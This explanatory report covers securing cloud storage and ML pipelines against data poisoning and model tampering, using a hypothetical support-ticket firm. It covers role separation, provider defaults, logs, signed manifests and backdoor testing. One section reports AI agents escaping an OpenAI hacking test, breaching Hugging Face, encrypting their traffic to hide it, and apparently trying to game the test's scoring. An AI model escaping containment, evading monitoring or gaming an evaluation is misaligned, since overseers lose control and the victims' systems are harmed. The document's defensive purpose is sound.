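A firm with several teams can't rely on every team to choose the right settings. Google's organisation policies and Microsoft's Azure Policy let an administrator apply one rule across all projects or accounts.

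Azure Policy can report a violation or prevent it. Microsoft's *Disable Shared Key authorization and enforce with Azure Policy* advises administrators to start in "Audit" mode, which lists the storage accounts that still accept the account key but blocks nothing. Once teams' programs no longer use the key, the administrator switches the rule to "Deny", and nobody can create a new account that accepts it. The rule against public storage works the same way. In "Deny" mode, any attempt to create a storage account that allows public access fails, according to SANS Internet Storm Center, which is run by a security training company.

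Some rules can only report violations. For example, the baseline for Azure Machine Learning lists a rule that machines should be in a virtual network, but the rule can only be set to "Audit" or "Disabled". An administrator can use it to find out that a team has put a cluster outside the network, but not to stop the team from doing so.

On Google Cloud, anyone with the Organization Policy Administrator role can delete one of these rules with a single command. The ticket firm should not give that role to the accounts its engineers use every day, because an intruder who stole one could switch off the protections before doing anything else.

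### Advice written for machine learning

Most of this advice applies to any kind of software. Amazon and Microsoft also publish some that deals with poisoned data and altered models.

AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* rates the risk of ignoring its advice as high and lists eight steps. They include recording who changed the training data, watching for shifts in the data, comparing each new model with the last, and keeping old versions of both data and models. Keeping old versions is probably the most useful step, provided an intruder can't alter those too.

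Other steps would do less for the ticket firm. Checking the data for shifts in its overall pattern would probably miss 250 invented tickets added by an intruder, because they would change only 0.5% of the data. Comparing models on the same test questions would probably miss a backdoor. AWS also recommends encryption, but a storage service decrypts files for any program with permission to use the key, and the firm's notebook needs that permission to work.

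None of the eight steps is to limit which roles can write to the training data, though that is the first thing to fix for a firm whose notebook, cluster and serving machine share one role. AWS comes closer to this advice in a security blog post for data scientists, where it presents familiar security controls as protection against data poisoning.

Microsoft's advice covers the finished model. Its cloud security benchmark is a general list of recommended controls, and Cheng (2025), in *Announcing Microsoft cloud security benchmark v2 (public preview)*, added AI security to it on 12 November 2025. The new part has seven recommendations. One, which Microsoft classes as "must have", is to deploy only models that have passed a formal approval:

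1. The firm keeps a central registry that records where each model came from and whether someone has approved it.
2. Automated checks verify the model's hash and scan it for backdoors before approval.
3. Different people develop, review and deploy models.
4. An Azure Policy rule set to "Deny" blocks any deployment whose model isn't on the approved list.

The rule in Microsoft's example compares a model's identifier and publisher with a list, which would stop an engineer from deploying a model downloaded from a stranger. It might not stop the attack that IBM's team carried out on Azure, because the identifier and publisher stay the same when someone overwrites the model file. The hash check comes before approval, so the firm would need to repeat it at every deployment to catch such a change.

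### Which role may write where at the ticket firm

The ticket firm could apply this advice by splitting each of its buckets in two. One ticket bucket would hold the original tickets and the other the cleaned ones. Newly trained models would go into a trial bucket, and a live bucket would hold only the model that customers use. Each program would then get its own role.

| Role | May read | May write |
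|---|---|---|
| Ticket exporter | Nothing | Original tickets, by adding new files only |
| Notebook | Original tickets, cleaned tickets | Cleaned tickets |
| Training job | Cleaned tickets, trial models | Trial models |
| Testing machine | Trial models | Nothing in the buckets |
| Release program | Trial models | Live models, the registry |
| Serving machine | Live models | Nothing |

With the split, an intruder on the cluster can overwrite a trial model or a checkpoint, but can't change the model customers are using. Someone who breaks into the notebook can poison the cleaned tickets, but the notebook's role can't change the original tickets, so the firm can discard the cleaned ones and clean the originals again.

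Only the release program can replace the live model, so it becomes the most valuable target. The firm should run it on a separate machine, require a second person to approve each release, and keep its credentials out of notebooks. The program should copy model files without loading them, because loading a malicious pickle file could run code under the program's role. For the same reason, testing runs on its own machine, under a role that can't write to any bucket.

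On Amazon, the firm would write a policy for each role. On Google Cloud, it would create a service account for each program, and Google's Storage Object Creator role would suit the ticket exporter. On Azure, it would give each program a managed identity, whose credentials Azure stores and replaces automatically. Microsoft recommends managed identities, but the customer has to turn them on for Azure Machine Learning.

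This arrangement is less convenient for the firm, because a data scientist who wants to try her new model on real customers has to wait for a release. It also leaves one way to tamper with the model. If an intruder poisons the cleaned tickets and nobody notices, the training job will produce a poisoned model. That model may pass its tests, in which case the release program will copy it to the live bucket even though everyone's permissions are working as intended.

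### When the defaults changed

The main changes came within about fifteen months of each other:

| Change | When it took effect | Existing resources | How a customer can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: public access blocked and ACLs off | April 2023 | Not covered | Remove the block or turn ACLs on for a bucket |
| Microsoft: anonymous access blocked | September to November 2023 | Not covered | Allow it on an account, or opt out for a whole subscription |
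| Google: seven rules for new organisations | 3 May 2024 | Not covered | Change or delete a rule |
| Google: leaked keys disabled | 16 June 2024 | Covered | Opt out |

AWS introduced the block on public access in 2018 and the option to turn off ACLs in 2021. *Amazon S3 will automatically enable S3 Block Public Access* (AWS, 2022) explains that buckets created in the web console already had both settings by default. Buckets created by a program or a template didn't, and AI teams often create storage that way. On 5 April 2023, AWS began applying both settings to every new bucket, and the change had reached all its regions by 27 April (AWS, 2023).

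Microsoft also began by making the block optional. Its *Choose to allow or disallow blob public access on Azure Storage accounts* (2020) introduced an account-wide setting to block public access. Data in a new account was private, but anyone with the right permissions could make a container public unless the owner had turned on the block. Three years later, *Azure Storage updating some default security settings on new accounts* (Chakraborti, 2023) announced that new accounts would block public access by default. The change applied first to accounts created in the web portal, then to those created by programs and templates.

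Google's seven rules apply to all organisations created on or after 3 May 2024, and to some created from February to April that year. If a customer's organisation dates from 2023, a project started today still follows that organisation's existing rules.

Google scans public code repositories for service account keys and used to notify the owner when it found one. Since June 2024 it has disabled such keys automatically for both new and existing customers, according to Google Cloud. Including existing customers makes this change the exception in the table. It was perhaps easier to justify for them than the other changes, because a key that anyone can copy is dangerous whatever its owner meant to do with it.

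The providers had a practical reason to leave other existing resources unchanged. A public bucket may be serving the images on someone's website, and closing it without warning would break the site. But old buckets and accounts are also the most likely to have forgotten rules.

### The argument over who is responsible

Cloud providers say that customers control these settings. Microsoft responded to its researchers' mistake by saying that users should create and manage SAS tokens properly, as with any secret.

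Wiz instead blamed the design of the links, and Redmondmag's *Microsoft Addresses Misconfigured Token Exposing 38TB of Microsoft Data* (2023) quotes Wiz's advice to use such links as little as possible. A few months earlier, Redmondmag's *Iffy Azure Storage Default Setting Getting Nixed in August* (2023) had criticised Azure's old default setting for anonymous access.

Google has since accepted much of the critics' argument. It says the default configuration of older organisations on its cloud gives "unrestricted access" that can leave customers open to breaches, and it calls the Editor role it used to grant automatically "overly permissive". De Burgh and Kapoor write that Google is moving away from requiring customers to secure its products themselves, and that customers instead start with strict settings and read the documentation to learn how to loosen them.

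Microsoft also promised in 2023 to build its advice on SAS tokens into the default settings for storage accounts. According to its documentation, owners still have to turn on two of the most useful controls themselves, one that limits how long links last and one that blocks use of the account key. Microsoft could reasonably turn on either for new accounts, though blocking the key would break many older programs.

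The guidance is a weak substitute for safe defaults. Microsoft's baseline for Azure Machine Learning carries a warning that it may be out of date, because it follows the first version of the security benchmark. Microsoft has no baselines for version 2 yet, so the ticket firm's engineer would have to combine the old product-specific list with the newer general one. She would also need to know that the firm was responsible for most of the items.

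Stricter defaults also cause problems for people who had done nothing wrong. One reader of Chakraborti's announcement worried about static websites that rely on public storage. On GitHub, a developer of GAM, a tool for administering Google's office software, warned that Google's new rules would break the way the tool uses service account keys. The developer suggested encouraging administrators to run GAM more securely or, if that wasn't possible, having the tool switch off the rules for its own project, with a warning to the administrator that this reduced their security.

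The critics have the better argument when a provider can foresee a mistake and easily block it. Few customers need a storage link that lasts thirty years, and those who do could ask for one. The critics' argument is weaker for an open job API or a notebook without a password, because the customer installed that software and opened the firewall to it. A provider that blocked all such connections would also block ordinary websites.

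### Whether the new defaults have reduced exposure

In their announcements, the providers don't say how many buckets or accounts were public before and after each change. The number probably fell, because people often leave default settings alone, but there is little evidence of how far.

Complaints at least show that the rules stop people. In *Service account key creation is disabled*, a Google Cloud Community thread with 35 replies, a user asks about the error message that appears when Google's rule blocks a new key. One reply suggests using a safer way to log in or asking an administrator for an exception. If most people take the exception, the default will only delay the exposure.

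Zukas's 2026 survey found over 350,000 Amazon buckets whose files anyone could list, three years after Amazon changed its default. This count doesn't show whether the change reduced public exposure, because some of the buckets may be older than the change and owners may have opened others on purpose. The survey also can't be compared directly with Cyble's earlier count, because the two covered different numbers of providers.

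Two cases show gaps in the defaults. The 302.ai container was open to everyone in August 2026, almost three years after Microsoft began blocking anonymous access on new accounts. Presumably the account was older than the change, or someone had allowed public access again. In June 2026, Truffle Security found thousands of working Google service account keys in public datasets, two years after Google began disabling leaked keys automatically. Google's announcement mentions the code hosts GitHub and GitLab, whereas these keys were in datasets on Hugging Face.

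Amazon could produce much better evidence from its own records. Before April 2023, only buckets created in the web console had the block on public access by default. Amazon could compare the share of program-created buckets that became public in the months before and after the change, and use the console buckets to check whether something else changed at the same time. Outsiders can't easily do this because they rarely know when or how someone created a bucket.

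Microsoft also restricts how outsiders may test for write access. It told Trend Micro that researchers who use a token to reach data that isn't theirs break the rules of its bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws. They may still report a suspicious link without testing it. The rule protects customers, but it also means only Microsoft can count how many such links would let a stranger overwrite a model.

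## How to find out whether data or models were changed

Suppose the support-ticket firm learns that strangers have been able to write to its ticket bucket for the past month. An engineer can close the bucket in a minute, but to find out whether anyone changed a ticket, she needs something to compare the tickets with, such as an earlier copy, a list of hashes or a log of every write. If the firm had none of these before the exposure, it can't create them afterwards.

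### Confirmed cases of tampering

Wiz, Oligo, Sysdig, Cado Security, Aqua Security and Microsoft have published investigations of exposed AI systems. None of them reports a confirmed case in which an attacker used a cloud misconfiguration to alter training data or replace a model. Other investigators may have seen such a case, and a victim may have chosen not to disclose one.

The closest cases are the altered RAGFlow application, the encryption script in Aqua Security's honeypot and the malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face. None of them is known to have changed a company's training data or a model in its storage. Strangers could have altered models with the leaked write tokens that Ayrey found, but the tokens aren't evidence that anyone did.

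### Why so few known cases prove little

Owners notice cryptocurrency mining because it slows their machines and raises their bills, as it did for victims of the ShadowRay campaigns. Editing 250 tickets does not raise the bill or delay the next training run, so owners can't rely on these signs to detect it.

A successful edit produces what looks like an ordinary mistake. If a customer reports that the firm's model gave a wrong phone number for refunds, staff will probably assume that the model made it up, since language models do that anyway. Nobody would check the training data unless they suspected tampering, and confirming it would require an older copy of the data or a log.

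A lack of public reports is weak evidence that no tampering has happened. Suppose each case of tampering has a 1% chance of being discovered and published. Attackers could then tamper with 300 models, and there would be about a 5% chance (0.99 to the power of 300) that the public had heard of none. If the chance of discovery were 50%, the chance of hearing of none would fall to about 3% after just five cases. The true chance of discovery is unknown, but it is surely much lower for a quiet edit than for a cryptocurrency miner.

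### What Hugging Face checked after its breach

In July 2026, a system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face after escaping from an OpenAI test of its hacking ability. It got in with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the software Hugging Face uses to process datasets. Those flaws weren't misconfigurations, but *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT consultancy noze, attributes how far the system got afterwards to three misconfigurations. One was a shared account that had administrator rights over several clusters because of a set-up error.

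Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) is an example of what a company can establish after an incident. The company said it had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications it hosts for users). It made a stronger claim about its own software packages and container images (packaged programs ready to run), which it said it had verified as clean.

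The company published a longer and more definite report on 27 July. In its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company says the intruder accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to the test it was taking. It says no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

| What Hugging Face examined | What it found | Basis |
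|---|---|---|
| Published images and packages | No changes | Their hashes match the expected ones |
| Source code | No unauthorised changes, though the intruder had permission to make them | A review of the repositories |
| An internal database | The intruder read it but didn't write to it | An examination of the machines involved |
| Customers' models and datasets | Five datasets accessed, nothing else affected | Apparently a reconstruction of the intruder's actions |

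The hash comparison in the first row gives the strongest evidence because it works whether or not anyone saw the intruder act. The evidence in the last row depends on how complete the reconstruction is. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and matched them with its own logs. Many came from logs that the intruder had left on an outside machine. The company retrieved those logs while it was stopping the attack, but few victims will be able to do the same.

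The intruder had also disguised its traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets the intruder had taken, and investigators found the rest after working out its encryption key. Hugging Face says it deciphered most of the intruder's encrypted commands. The July disclosure doesn't mention a file-by-file comparison of customers' models with earlier hashes.

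A statement that no altered package shipped doesn't mean the intruder lacked write access, and a log review covers only the machines whose logs the reviewers had. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary, calls such results "bounded findings" and points out that Hugging Face corrected its account several times, including its description of the five datasets.

Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Neither aim would have given them a reason to alter someone else's model, so the lack of tampering is weak evidence of what a hostile intruder with the same access would have done.

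Most of the findings come from the parties involved. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's report. OpenAI (2026) named the security firm CrowdStrike as one of the advisers helping it validate what its models had done on Hugging Face's network. When noze summarised the report, it listed independent forensic confirmation as still missing.

### Which logs record changes to a file

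AWS, Azure and Google Cloud keep a basic log of changes to a customer's settings by default. It can show when someone made a bucket public, and therefore when an exposure began. The free history goes back 90 days on AWS and Azure and 400 days on Google Cloud. These logs don't record who read or overwrote an individual ticket, and the owner has to turn on a separate log for that.

| Service | Log of individual files | On by default? | A gap that matters here |
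|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 | CloudTrail data events | No | Nothing from before the owner turned it on |
| Amazon S3 | Server access logs | No | Amazon doesn't promise to deliver every entry |
| Google Cloud Storage | Data Access audit logs | No | Requests for files that are open to everyone |
| Azure Storage | Resource logs in Azure Monitor | No | The name of the person who used a SAS token |

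The gap in Google's log is a problem because the owner most needs the log when a bucket has been open to everyone. Google's older usage logs do cover requests to public buckets, but the owner has to turn those on too.

On Azure, the log entry for a request made with a SAS token shows the caller's network address and which token was used, but anyone who had the token could have made the request. If Microsoft's researchers had turned logging on, the logs might have shown whether anyone overwrote a model through their link, but probably not who did it.

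Stolen credentials cause a similar problem on all three services. If an intruder takes the notebook role's credentials, the log records the intruder's writes as the notebook's. The engineer has to look for other signs, such as an unfamiliar address or a write when nobody was working.

A log entry also doesn't include the file's content. It can show that the notebook role overwrote ticket 31,407 at 02:14, but the firm needs the old version to see that the phone number changed.

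Owners probably leave these logs off mainly because of their cost. Each training run that reads the ticket firm's 50,000 files would add 50,000 log entries. The firm could log only writes, which are far fewer and show most tampering. It would then have no record of which training run read an altered ticket, but could usually work that out from the job's start time.

The firm should store its logs in a separate account that the notebook and cluster roles can't write to, so that an intruder using those roles can't delete the evidence. CloudTrail can also sign a hash of its log files every hour, which lets the firm detect missing or altered files.

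An owner with no logs can still check when each file last changed. The storage service sets that date itself, so an intruder who overwrites a ticket can't backdate it. If the firm last exported tickets on 1 March and the bucket was open in April, any ticket with an April date needs an explanation. This check doesn't work for deleted files or for files that the firm's own programs have since rewritten.

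### A manifest for 50,000 tickets

A manifest lists each file with its cryptographic hash. An owner who makes one before any tampering can use it to detect changes without logs.

*AI Data Security* (2025) is a guide from the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends hashing datasets, signing the original version, and having whoever makes a later change sign the new one. It also recommends keeping an append-only record of changes, which people can add entries to but not remove them from.

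For the ticket firm, it could work like this:

1. The data scientist cleans the tickets and a colleague approves them.
2. A signing program, on its own machine, reads each of the 50,000 files and calculates its SHA-256 hash. This is a 64-character code that comes out completely different if even one character of the ticket changes.
3. The program writes each file's name and hash on one line, and adds a version number and date at the top. The list takes up about 4 MB.
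4. The program signs the list with a private key that no other program can use. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the list hasn't changed since.
5. The program stores the list in a third bucket, which the training job can read but not write to.
6. Before each run, the training job copies the tickets to its own disk, checks the signature on the list, hashes the copies and compares the results.
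7. If anything differs, the job stops and alerts someone.

The tickets are short, so hashing them takes about a second, and fetching the files takes most of the time. The NSA advises owners to stop training if the check fails and to audit the whole database for changes.

| What an intruder did after the signing | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| Edited the phone number in ticket 31,407 | One hash that doesn't match |
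| Added 250 invented tickets | 250 files that aren't on the list |
| Deleted 40 warnings about a refund scam | 40 names on the list without a file |
| Put back last year's tickets and last year's signed list | Nothing, unless the job expects a particular version number |

Many simple checking programs miss the case in the second row. A program that only looks up each file on the list will find all 50,000 tickets intact but miss the 250 extra ones. To detect those, it also has to list what is in the bucket.

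A training job has to use the same copies of the files that it checked. If it checks the files in the bucket and then fetches them again, an intruder could change one in between. Unit 42's program replaced an uploaded model within about a second, so keeping the gap short does not prevent tampering. A job that streams its data from storage would have to check each file as it arrives.

### How the check fails if one role can write to everything

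Suppose the firm skips the signature and keeps the manifest in the ticket bucket. The notebook's role can write to that bucket. An intruder who breaks into the notebook edits 250 tickets, calculates their new hashes, replaces those 250 lines in the manifest and uploads it. The training job then compares all 50,000 tickets with their hashes in the manifest, and every one matches.

The checksums that storage services calculate have the same weakness. They are meant to detect files damaged in transit, and when an intruder replaces a file, the service calculates a new checksum that matches the replacement.

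A signature prevents this only if the intruder can't use the private key. If the data scientist signs the manifest from her notebook and the key is in a file on that machine, the intruder can sign the altered manifest. The public key needs protection too, because an intruder who can replace it with their own can make a forged signature pass.

An intruder who controls the training machine can take the easier option of removing the check from the training code. The firm can therefore trust the result only if the check runs somewhere the intruder doesn't control, such as the machine that runs the signing program.

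Tampering is harder to detect in the cleaned tickets, because the notebook is supposed to change them. If an intruder poisons them before they are signed, the poisoned data will have a valid signature. The firm can reduce this risk by signing the original tickets as soon as the support system exports them. A separate machine can then run the approved cleaning code on those originals and compare the output with the data scientist's version. If the code gives the same output every time, any difference suggests that someone changed the data by hand.

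### Old versions and write-once storage

A manifest can show that ticket 31,407 changed, but it can't restore the old text. With file versioning, the owner can retrieve the earlier copy and compare it with the current one. In the ticket firm's case, the only difference would be a phone number, which would also show what the attacker wanted.

Versioning has to be on before the attack, and an intruder with permission to delete old versions can remove them. The notebook and the training job don't need that permission.

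Write-once storage stops anyone from deleting a protected file until a set date. In the strictest mode of Amazon's version, Object Lock, even the account's main administrator can't shorten that period. Google Cloud offers retention policies that an owner can lock permanently, and Azure offers immutable storage.

On Amazon, someone can still upload a new version of a locked file under the same name. The lock protects the old version, but a training job that loads the file by name gets the new one. To make sure the job uses the locked version, the firm has to record each file's version number in the manifest and have the job load that exact version. Google's retention policies prevent anyone from replacing a protected file.

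Write-once storage suits manifests, finished models and original tickets, since nobody should need to edit them. But if a customer asks the firm to delete personal data, the firm can't remove that customer's tickets until the lock expires. A lock of a few months might be a fair compromise, provided the firm checks its files more often than that.

### Signed models

The same method works for a finished model, and a standard tool for it already exists. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model signing software in April 2025. The software hashes every file in a model's folder, signs the list of hashes and saves the signature in a separate file. It can therefore detect changes to the tokenizer, configuration or wrapper code as well as the weights, as long as those files are in the folder.

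A publisher can sign with their own key, with a certificate from their organisation, or through Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to a login such as a work email address and records it in a public log. With Sigstore, the publisher has no long-lived key to lose.

Whoever loads the model has to check that the signature is valid and whose it is, because an intruder can validly sign a replacement model with their own key. The ticket firm's serving machine should therefore accept only signatures from the release program.

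If the machine checks this each time it loads the model, it will reject the file that an intruder uploaded on Wednesday, even though the registry still lists version 7 as approved.

### Signed records of training

A signed model doesn't show what data went into it. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform that records this automatically in an AI bill of materials, a list of everything that went into a model.

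A customer sends the platform a dataset, a model and settings, but can't run code on its machines. The platform then does the following:

1. It trains the model in an isolated environment.
2. It hashes the dataset, the original model, the finished model and the performance figures.
3. It records the settings, the software environment and the hashes in a standard format.
4. It signs the record with its own key.

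Anyone with the public key can later check whether a dataset or model matches the one in the record. In this design, the people who train the model don't keep the record, so they can't leave something out by accident or on purpose.

The team measured how long this takes on a computer with a mid-range graphics card:

| Passes through the training data | Training time | Time to make the signed record | Added time |
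|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.1 s | 0.39 s | 3.0% |
| 25 | 58.5 s | 0.39 s | 0.7% |
| 100 | 230.8 s | 0.38 s | 0.2% |

Creating the record takes about the same time however long training lasts, because the platform does it once, at the end. The test used small jobs, and the team varied the length of training but not the size of the files. Hashing a model of several hundred gigabytes would take minutes, but that is still a tiny share of the time it takes to train one, so the added time is probably negligible for large models too.

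The platform's main drawback is that it limits what customers can train and how. It handles only classification and regression in TensorFlow, one of the main machine-learning frameworks, so it couldn't fine-tune the ticket firm's language model with the firm's own code. Vandendriessche and colleagues restrict it on purpose, because a customer who could run any code during training could falsify the record. They call it a proof of concept that isn't ready for production. Other research projects protect the record with special processors that isolate a program from the rest of the machine, which ties the customer to particular hardware.

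Amazon SageMaker can record the steps and inputs that led to a model, so the team seems to go too far in saying that SageMaker, Google Colab and Kaggle Notebooks all lack built-in tracking of where a model came from. The team's narrower complaint, that none of the three gives outsiders cryptographic proof, is more convincing.

### What a signature can't show

A valid signature shows who approved a file and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that it was harmless when it was signed. If an intruder poisons training data before the company signs it, every later check of that data will still pass, and the check will fail if someone removes the poisoned records.

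Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that their own system checks whether a dataset has the right structure but lets through poisoned data in the right format. The malicious training add-on in *(A)iSpy* would cause the same problem for a signed model.

NSA therefore recommends examining the data as well, using software that looks for statistically unusual examples. It concedes that subtle edits that look valid to a human reviewer are harder to defend against. It also says that slow changes in a model's performance suggest the ordinary decline that occurs as the world changes, while abrupt changes suggest an attacker. This rule could help detect crude sabotage but not a backdoor.

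Even with this limit, a signature is useful because it narrows the question from whether anyone has ever changed the data to whether the data was sound when the firm signed it. The firm can try to answer that by having someone read a sample of tickets before signing.

### Restoring, retraining or testing

After an exposure, the firm should first close the access, cancel any credentials an intruder could have taken, and save the logs before they expire. Someone who still has a key with write access could overwrite any file the firm restores. Hugging Face rebuilt the machines that the intruder had controlled and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing other secrets as a precaution.

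What to do next depends on what the firm can prove:

| What the firm can show | What to do |
|---|---|
| The data and model both match signed manifests from before the exposure | Keep using them |
| The data match, but the model doesn't | Restore the signed model, or retrain on the data |
| The data changed before the last training run | Restore the data and retrain |
| The data changed after the last training run, and the model matches | Restore the data and keep the model |
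| There is nothing to compare with | Rebuild the data from its source and retrain |

Restoring from a copy is quick and cheap, but the copy has to be older than the exposure, which may have begun years earlier. Microsoft's researchers, for example, left storage links online for almost three years.

An owner without official backups may find other copies. Someone may have downloaded the model to a laptop before the exposure began, or a customer may still have last year's release. If the hash of that old copy matches the hash of the file in the bucket, the file hasn't changed since the download.

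Retraining is the safer choice if the ticket firm doubts its model but trusts its data. The firm can afford it, because fine-tuning on 50,000 tickets costs far less than training a model from scratch. It should start from a fresh copy of the original model, since an intruder could have altered the firm's own checkpoints. It can't check the old model by comparing it with the retrained one, because two training runs on the same data rarely produce exactly the same weights.

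If the firm retrains on data it hasn't checked, the new model may learn from the same poisoned data. If the firm has nothing to compare the data with, it can export the tickets from the support system again, which works as long as the intruder never reached that system. A company that collected its data from the web years ago may no longer have an original source to return to.

NSA also suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples. This may help against false answers, but the 250-document study, published five months after the guidance, suggests it protects poorly against a backdoor. NSA notes that the method can't repair an already trained model.

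Testing the suspect model for backdoors requires neither an old copy nor retraining, but current tests are not reliable enough to rule out a backdoor. The method in *Localize-and-Detect*, for example, missed more than 40% of the poisoned models.

That method's detection and false alarm rates can be used to estimate roughly how much a result should change the firm's suspicion. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 10% chance that an intruder planted a backdoor. If the test finds nothing, that chance falls only to about 5%, but if it raises an alarm, the chance rises to about two in three. An alarm is therefore a good reason to stop using the model, while a clean result should reassure the firm very little. This estimate makes the test look better than it would be for the firm, which, unlike the auditors in that study, wouldn't know which task to examine. The false alarm rate is also uncertain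 because it was measured on only 30 clean models.

Scanning the files for hidden code is still worthwhile, because it is cheap and looks for a different attack.

Some owners can neither restore nor retrain their model, for example because training cost millions and nobody kept a clean copy. They can still limit what a backdoor could do. If the ticket firm had to keep its suspect model, a separate program could insert the refund phone number from a list that staff maintain and block any reply that contains any other phone number. The model might still have a backdoor, but it could no longer send customers to a fraudulent phone line.
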